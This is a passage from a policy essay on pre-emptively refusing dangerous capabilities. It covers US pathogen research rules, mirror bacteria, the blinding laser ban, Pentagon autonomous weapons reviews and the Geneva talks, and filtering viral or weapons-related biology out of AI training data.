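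Even supporters of tighter rules feared that the policy's wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy expressly permits the development of medical products, so its text does not support her reading, but the number of suspended tuberculosis projects makes her worry about its effects reasonable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of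 risking a ban on useful work.

Much of the new system may not exist yet. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance, and it is unclear whether they met either deadline. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the reviews are in place. Unlike the scientists of 1974, who knew when their meeting would be, some researchers may have been waiting for 18 months as of December 2026 with no reviewer to apply to.

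### Definition, referral and reach

A funder's review can stop a dangerous project only if the rules cover it, someone refers it to the reviewers, and the reviewers judge it correctly. The share of dangerous projects stopped is roughly the product of these three proportions. For illustration, if the rules cover 80 per cent of dangerous projects, agencies refer a quarter of those, and the panel judges 80 per cent of the referred projects correctly, the review stops 16 per cent of dangerous projects. A perfect panel would raise this only to 20 per cent, while doubling the referral rate would raise it to 32 per cent. The calculation leaves out projects that researchers abandon or redesign to avoid review, and nobody knows the real figures. But it explains why the 2017 panel's judgement mattered less than the rules that determined which projects reached it.

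Referring every experiment for review is not a solution, because a wider definition also covers harmless work. Reviewers then have less time for each case, and researchers may avoid a whole field. The 2017 definition was probably too narrow, but the 2025 suspension apparently covered a good deal of work that was not especially dangerous.

The biggest change in the 2026 policy is who refers proposals for review. Under the 2017 framework, the agency that wanted to fund the work did this. A funding agency has some interest in seeing good science go ahead, though NIH does not promote a single product as the FAA promoted the supersonic airliner. Now the researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and an official at the institution must certify the statement. The funding agency looks for cases they have missed. The board may also audit a random sample of up to 25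 per cent of the statements that a project is not covered, and a researcher who makes a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Audits let reviewers look for the first time at work that nobody sent them. Even at the maximum audit rate, they would still miss three-quarters of the wrong statements in a given year, and the policy lets them audit fewer or none. Researchers know their experiments best, but they also have more to lose than the agencies did by admitting that their work is covered, so audits will have to be frequent enough to outweigh this incentive.

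The limited reach of funding-based review has become a bigger problem since the 1970s, when NIH funded nearly the whole field. In 2022, HHS could oversee privately funded work on enhanced pathogens only if the pathogen was on a list of regulated agents, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much such research there was. The list also has gaps. CDC added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in 2021, after an official at one institution volunteered that researchers there were planning experiments. The new listing did not cover a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains that Boston University scientists reported the following year.

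Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must now report their privately funded gain-of-function research every year. Institutions that receive no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although refusing may count against them if they apply for federal money later. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, is mostly exempt.

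Other new American rules on biology also apply only to institutions that receive federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes this point about the screening of DNA orders. NIH also plans to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, and took comments on the plan until 19 October 2026. The draft would cover naturally occurring pathogens as well as modified organisms, but it would still bind only institutions with NIH support, according to the comparison published by NIH (2026).

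The U.S. Government acknowledges in the first footnote of its July policy that ending dangerous gain-of-function research at every American institution would require a new law. The government has asked a working group to look into such a law.

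## Mirror bacteria, a capability refused before it exists

The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. A mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary bacterium but be built from mirror-image versions of its molecules. Several scientists who once hoped to build one now think nobody should.

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they have two possible forms that are mirror images and, like left and right hands, can't be rotated to match. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its parts would still fit one another, so with suitable food it should grow normally.

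A mirror bacterium's reversed molecules would not fit those of other living things. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that prey on bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that mirror bacteria could evade many of these defences, kill people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, but they think even a much less versatile organism could do irreversible harm. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a bacterium's molecules at once, so mirror life will exist only if someone makes it.

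### How the assessment came about

In 1992, chemists at Purdue University warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Few researchers followed up on the warning, and some saw this isolation from normal life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that *Regenesis*, a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, presented mirror life as a contained system that would leave other organisms alone.

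In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. One of them, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. Glass also recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then gave researchers a grant to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, and *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

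The doubts started elsewhere, with research into catastrophic biological risks by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2019 the foundation began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study several of these risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman put the problem to leading ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him.

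By late 2023 a larger group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and asking experts to disprove it. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and says she is embarrassed that she wasn't the one to raise the risks. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells must first detect and seize an invader, using proteins that are themselves handed.

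The Science article appeared in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included Adamala, Church and Glass, and Think Global Health counts two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies among them. They wrote that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Later estimates are usually 10 to 30 years.

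"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it. The paper argues that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This applies even to versions with built-in safeguards, because someone could later remove them. The paper recommends barring research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asks funders to state publicly that they won't pay for it. It proposes no new limits on making mirror molecules for research and medicine, and says that most research on synthetic cells should continue.

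Scientists who argue against their own research plans are unusually credible. But the support the group later received is less independent than it looks. Several of its members set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose funders include Coefficient Giving, and the fund helped organise or requested some of the later meetings.

### Who has agreed, and who is bound

The fund and the Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on the subject in Paris on 12 and 13 June 2025. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders joined the workshops. According to the Institut Pasteur, they agreed that nobody should create mirror life and that funders could help by refusing to pay for it. A technical workshop in Manchester followed in September. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) notes that Germany's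 Central Commission for Biological Safety also endorsed the Science article's recommendations that month.

The US National Academies held a workshop the same month at the fund's request, but took no position. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record varied views on the threat and a complaint that significant evidence was lacking. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than most and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for something like a dedicated global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible.

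None of these statements binds a laboratory. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) applies the organization's general framework for overseeing risky research to this case, but the framework is guidance for governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not support work towards a mirror organism, but each can enforce this only on its own grants. The main British public funder has added mirror biology to its list of topics with potential for misuse. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life.

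The American ban five months later is the firmest rule so far, but it applies only to federally funded research. Eleven days after the ban, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to start on legislation and treaties because they take so long. The RAND report also recommends that the country renounce mirror life outright, even if it suspects a rival of working on it, and cooperate with China as well as with allies. The majority of Oppenheimer's committee wanted an equally unconditional commitment in 1949. The argument for one is stronger for mirror life, because a mirror bacterium could kill the people who made it, so a country would gain little by matching a rival's. But the commitment would not restrain a government that believed it could control the organism as a weapon, and Kalra and colleagues list that belief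 among the reasons someone might build one.

### Is the danger overstated?

Nobody has tested the effects of a mirror bacterium, because none exists. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that he would put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to the human race. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, says the organisms are far beyond present science and that speculation should not guide decisions.

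There are also specific objections. Some sugars called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including on pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both. Participants in a British government roundtable pointed out that a mismatch between reversed molecules and the host could stop some bacteria from invading its cells, and that nobody knew whether this disadvantage would outweigh the advantage of evading the immune system (Government Office for Science, *Mirror life*, 2025). David Bikard, who heads the synthetic biology unit at the Institut Pasteur, thinks current data suggest that mirror bacteria could survive outdoors, but says the environment might be toxic to them.

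James Smith, who runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, answered the point about invasion by telling 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium would need only to grow in order to cause harm. The roundtable participants agreed that even a little growth inside a host could be harmful. They also thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infected patient, but nobody could give antibiotics to an entire ecosystem.

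The objection about glycans is stronger, because it shows that handedness alone does not hide a molecule from the immune system. But it does not show that immune systems would cope with an organism in which everything is reversed. Fady and a colleague ran computer simulations in 2025 suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on immune evasion is less certain, and Fady calls it the next big thing to check.

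According to the roundtable's notes, people will not understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being". If so, no one could meet the burden of proof set in 2024, and the refusal would in effect be permanent. The Institut Pasteur answers that researchers can learn a lot by exposing natural bacteria to mirror molecules, since the mismatch is the same as for mirror bacteria among natural molecules. Fady's centre has listed other experiments that would not bring anyone closer to a mirror organism. The results could weaken or strengthen the case against mirror life, although they could hardly show how a living population would spread.

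### Where to draw the line in enabling research

Most of the dispute now concerns the steps leading to a mirror bacterium. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules, often for medicine, while biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that experts worry about the combination of the two fields. A ban on research that aims at mirror life would still allow work in both fields that could unintentionally bring it closer.

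Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules. Natural enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so mirror drugs can last longer in the body, and two drugs made with mirror amino acids, degarelix and difelikefalin, are already on sale. The Science article proposed stopping work much later, at a full set of the mirror genes or mirror proteins needed for a cell. The British roundtable suggested capping the length of mirror DNA, which would still allow the short strands useful in medicine, but noted that rules on long strands would affect research on using mirror DNA to store data.

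Adamala and others would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and nobody has made a mirror version. Adamala thinks that once someone does, the remaining steps to mirror bacteria would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does, and he sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. At the National Academies workshop, Ellington suggested that the ribosome might be a red line, although he rated the overall threat low. Another speaker there thought significant technical hurdles might remain even after a mirror ribosome was made.

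Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one for manufacturing outside cells if its makers never put it into a cell. But a promise by the first laboratory would not bind another that copied its method.

So where to draw the line depends on how much work would remain beyond it, and experts disagree about that. If little would remain, a late line gives governments hardly any time to notice that someone has crossed it. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs and think containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. That favours drawing the line at the mirror ribosome rather than at a full set of genes or proteins. Stopping there would mean giving up some possible drugs, but no existing product depends on a mirror ribosome, and regulators could lift the restriction if the immune experiments gave reassuring results.

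Another approach is to judge each experiment separately. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of the American biosecurity board, proposes that researchers first ask whether a dangerous experiment addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity. A mirror bacterium would probably fail this test, while a mirror ribosome for making drugs could be argued either way. This approach is more flexible than a fixed line, but a series of individually reasonable approvals could still lead to a mirror bacterium.

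### What made agreement easier, and whether it holds for AI

Mirror bacteria are close to what we can call a *separable goal*, one that researchers can give up while keeping nearly everything else they want from their field. Chemists can still make mirror molecules, and biologists can still build ordinary cells. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the Science article, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that researchers once proposed mirror cells as factories for mirror molecules, but that better chemical synthesis has made them unnecessary for that purpose. The other motive he gives is the challenge of making such cells.

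The British roundtable was less sure. It found that chemists could not yet make some promising mirror molecules in large amounts, and called large-scale production a key motive for developing mirror organisms. We lose little by giving up the organisms today, but that loss could grow if mirror drugs succeed and chemical manufacturing does not keep up with demand.

The small number of possible builders also helped. Smith estimates that making mirror life would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. According to Ireland, no group is known to be working on it, although Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

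| What helped | Mirror bacteria | A dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| No product close to market | Yes | Mostly no, because companies already sell the general models in which such abilities appear |
| Few groups able to build it | Yes, for now | Partly, because few companies can train a frontier model but anyone who obtains the weights can copy it |
| A separable goal | Mostly | Depends on the capability |
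| Benefits available by other routes | Mostly, though large-scale production is disputed | Depends on the capability |

The ability to help make a biological weapon is a better candidate for a similar refusal than the ability to improve AI without human direction. Hardly any customer has a legitimate need for help with a biological weapon, although the knowledge behind it overlaps with ordinary medicine and microbiology. The ability to improve AI is much harder to separate from the programming and research skills that companies are trying to sell, because it draws on those same skills.

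A mirror bacterium is also clearly defined, and building one would take deliberate work by many people. But AI capabilities come in degrees and can emerge from general training without anyone aiming for them, so a developer could sincerely renounce a capability and still produce it.

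## Weapons reviewed before development, from blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

Most governments already have a duty to check weapons before they build them, whereas the rules sought by scientists who oppose mirror life mostly do not exist yet. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the protection of people in war. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon or method of fighting, a state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty begins with study, a state should make its first check before it commits to building anything.

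More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have found evidence of regular reviews in only about 20. The United States never ratified it, although the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Few results become public because Article 36 does not require states to publish them, the reviews discuss how a weapon performs and how an enemy might defeat it, and ministries treat their lawyers' advice as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often reviews have stopped a weapon, or how often they have only changed its design or limited its use.

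The review is also narrow, because the lawyers ask only whether existing law forbids the weapon. The general rules against causing unnecessary suffering and striking soldiers and civilians without distinction are broad, so a weapon that most people would find appalling can still pass.

### Blinding lasers

In 1988 the US Army's lawyers reviewed anti-personnel lasers and concluded that using them against enemy soldiers would be lawful. The review is one of the few that a government has published. Defenders of such weapons pointed out that the law already lets soldiers kill one another with bullets and shells, and asked why blinding should be worse.

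The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy someone's sight from far away. Surgeons cannot repair severe laser damage to the retina. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 with eye doctors, psychologists, laser specialists, military officers and lawyers. The meetings amounted to a technology assessment, and an easier one than most. Doctors knew from accidents what a laser does to an eye, and they knew how people cope with sudden blindness, so the harm could be predicted before the weapon spread. Sweden pressed for a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional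 Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons.

By then some of these weapons were nearly ready. In 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch described at least ten American programmes for lasers that could blind people. One was the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier would mount on a rifle to find and disable enemy sights. The same year a Chinese state company offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs and advertised its ability to injure soldiers' eyes.

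The United States had opposed a ban for years. On 1 September 1995, a few weeks before a CCW conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that the United States would support negotiations to prohibit them. Human Rights Watch and members of Congress had been pressing for this, but the Pentagon also had its own reasons. Cheap blinding lasers would threaten American pilots if adversaries acquired them, and Perry's policy kept every laser the armed forces considered vital. In October the Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, and on 13 October the conference adopted Protocol IV.

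The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes with no prospect of recovery. It does not expressly forbid developing or making such lasers, and it has no inspectors. States may still use lasers against optical equipment, even if the beam happens to blind the person looking through it. They may also use weaker lasers that dazzle people temporarily, although they must take all feasible precautions against blinding anyone permanently. The ICRC had wanted the ban to cover deliberate blinding by any laser.

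The ban came after blinding lasers had been developed but before armies had widely fielded them. China joined the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000. Blinding lasers might have failed even without a ban, since a rifle does most of what they do. But the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser within weeks of changing its policy, while the conference was still meeting. The campaign for a ban therefore very probably stopped at least that programme. The legal review of 1988 had stopped no programmes. Existing law allowed the weapon, so governments had to make a new rule to ban it.

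### Directive 3000.09 and its two approvals

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The United States has a special review for these weapons in addition to the ordinary legal review. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the policy as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires three senior officials to approve a covered system before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military puts it into use, but it does not ban any weapon.

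| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and procedures allow it |
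| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

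At the first approval, the officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop the attack or request an operator's input.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, because reviewers ask for plans and design features when there is nothing to test and for results when there is. But for most programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and passed a preliminary design review. The Pentagon can pay for years of research and build prototypes before the three officials review anything, so much of the capability may exist by the first approval.

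"Appropriate" is also a loose standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government wrote in a 2018 paper that the word is flexible and that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Human judgment in this sense can mean a commander deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control each shot.

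Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

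The defensive exemptions are easy to justify, because a ship's gun has only seconds to hit an incoming missile and the Navy has used such systems for decades. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to police, because it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A drone that waits for an operator to choose its target may need little more than new software to choose for itself. Commanders need a new approval to make or use such a change, but outsiders would not see whether they had asked for one.

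Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews in a case of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver. Under legislative text collected by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the report is due within 30 days and must include the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver will last.

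### What the reviews have produced

The Pentagon has made very little public about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found officials much less open four years later. One said the process had started but the details were classified, and the Pentagon repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon.

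The military may have had no weapon of this kind ready for formal development by 2019 or, more worryingly, the exemptions may have covered the weapons it did have. Programme managers may also have kept an operator in the design partly to avoid the review, in which case the review had a real effect that no count could show. Outsiders faced the same uncertainty about the government's panel on dangerous pathogens, with its four referrals in eight years. They know even less about the weapons reviews, because they have no figure for the years since 2019.

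Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. A few committees should be able to learn from these reports whether officials have ever refused to approve such a weapon. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing any, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

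On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum also orders yearly reviews of the directive to keep up with AI. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", combined with the short deadline, raised serious questions. He worried that weapons might hit American troops or civilians in allied countries. He also thought an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident so that the host country would expel American forces.

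In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official answered that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". That was an odd answer, because the phrase usually describes semi-autonomous weapons, where a person picks the target. The directive exists because the military might want weapons that select targets without a person, and it sets out how to approve them. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to require by law human judgment over the use of force.

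Horowitz has a point, since an army has no use for a weapon that attacks its own side. That gives commanders a reason to test weapons, but a weaker reason to refuse one that works well and mainly endangers other people.

The update was due in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote and only has to tell the defence committees within 30 days. The NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules just as easily in the 1970s, but it did so after experience showed that the organisms were safer than feared. The Pentagon has published no comparable safety record for autonomous weapons. A Senate bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports of accidents.

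The pressure to field these weapons is growing. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It is due to start operating by October 2027, and its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The directive's reviewers also work for Hegseth. Their position resembles the FAA's with the supersonic airliner, except that they do not run the programmes themselves.

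### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same convention that banned blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At a review conference in November 2026, a group of seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico pushed for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

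The United States preferred voluntary guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war provide a framework. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the US position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States had formally asked at least six other governments for support. Russia also argued that existing law was enough, and India and Turkey took a similar view. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Israel also opposed binding rules.

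Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the final night. He works for an organisation that wants a treaty and is scathing about the process, but he is specific about the wording. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

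On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. He told the news agency AFP that the talks should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. This is the first time the group has been asked to draft an instrument, but the United States and Russia can each still veto the result.

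Løvold thinks states that want a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997 and got their treaty within a year, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

### Why the laser ban came in time

Blinding lasers were banned in 1995 after the United States changed its position. The ban required it to give up very little, because blinding was close to a separable goal, like the mirror bacterium. The Pentagon kept its rangefinders, its guided bombs and its lasers for use against enemy sensors. The consensus rule cannot explain why autonomous weapons have not been banned too, because it also applied in 1995. Slowness alone cannot explain it either, since the blinding laser ban took nine years from the first proposal and the process for autonomous weapons has taken twelve so far.

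Autonomy is worth much more to an army than blinding lasers were. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that picks its own targets can carry on without it. American officials also argue that automated targeting could be more accurate and kill fewer civilians. People made a humanitarian case for blinding lasers too, because they blind soldiers instead of killing them, but the armed forces had no great need for the weapon.

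Blinding lasers also gave rivals less reason to match each other than autonomous weapons do, because owning one does not protect a pilot from someone else's. The Pentagon therefore gained more from a ban than from matching China. Autonomous drones can fight other drones, and officials have said that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb made much the same argument.

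Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers. An eye test can show whether someone is blind, but governments have not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and a software change can move a drone from one category to another. This makes a ban harder to write and to check, though Protocol IV has no means of checking compliance either, and whether it bans a particular laser weapon also depends on what the makers designed the weapon to do.

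By 2026 armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A ban on all autonomous weapons was never likely, since it would have prohibited the guns that protect ships from missiles. A narrower ban, on weapons that select and attack people without supervision, would have been closer to the laser protocol. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already draws a similar distinction, treating supervised defence against objects more leniently than attacks on people. The best time to propose the narrower ban was probably around 2014, when armies had less to give up. It may still be possible, but each new drone programme increases what they would lose.

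## Leaving dangerous biology out of AI models

Some developers of AI models for biology have voluntarily left viruses that infect people out of their training data, to avoid giving the models a dangerous ability. This is probably the clearest decision so far not to build a specific AI capability. Armies, by contrast, have been reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.

A biological AI model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. In training, a DNA model repeatedly predicts the next letter of a genome, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Evolution removes most harmful mutations, so they are rare in genomes, and a well-trained model gives them a low probability. Biologists can therefore use the model to estimate whether a mutation is harmful before testing it in a laboratory. They can also use it to write new sequences.

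A model learns these skills from examples. If its training data contain no viruses of a certain kind, it cannot learn the patterns specific to them, and its predictions about them are of little use. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI tools for biology will probably continue to need large datasets. Well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to a summary of that report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026).

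### The Evo 2 decision

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released a DNA model called Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists from three universities. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, including the genomes of bacteria, plants and people. The team published the weights, the code and the training data. They had excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. Arc's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), used the broader word "pathogens", but *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes excluding only viruses.

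The developers made this decision, and they do not mention any outside body that could have overruled them. They had already left the same viruses out of the previous model, Evo 1. After Evo 1 was published, outside experts warned about accidents and misuse, and the Evo 2 team worked with them on what to exclude and how to test the result. Two of these experts, Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford and Jassi Pannu, now at Johns Hopkins, also co-authored the Evo 2 paper, so the advisers were not fully independent. But they advised on the choice of data, whereas the SPICE panel met only after the research councils had chosen the project.

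Three tests suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its probabilities for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although for bacterial and human proteins it was competitive with the best similar models. When the team tried to make it produce proteins of human viruses, the results were effectively random. The developers ran these tests themselves, but anyone can repeat them because the weights are public, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon can check its weapons reviews in this way.

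Evo 2 still worked well for other tasks. It was more than 90 per cent accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer. It could generate DNA resembling the whole genome of a very simple bacterium. Researchers also used it to design viruses that infect bacteria, some of which killed their hosts, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Virologists lost the most, because they cannot use Evo 2 as released to study how a human virus might change.

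ESM3, a family of protein models that the company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, was a forerunner of Evo 2. For the small version with public weights, the company removed data on viruses and on some proteins found in organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It offered the larger versions only through an online service.

Both companies and nonprofits have their own reason to exclude data. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and users can often remove safeguards added after training. Developers have sometimes cited filtered training data as a justification for releasing weights at all, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Giving up one ability therefore strengthened the Evo 2 team's case for publishing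 everything else.

### Filtering the text that language models learn from

This is harder to do with language models, because dangerous facts are scattered through a huge amount of text on other subjects. Two studies published in August 2025 tested whether filtering could still work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The models learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To filter out dangerous biology, the researchers first checked documents against a list of technical terms and kept those containing fewer than two, which were over 90 per cent of the total. In the strictest version, they removed all the others. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and the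 researchers kept those it classed as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that did not show the choices together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

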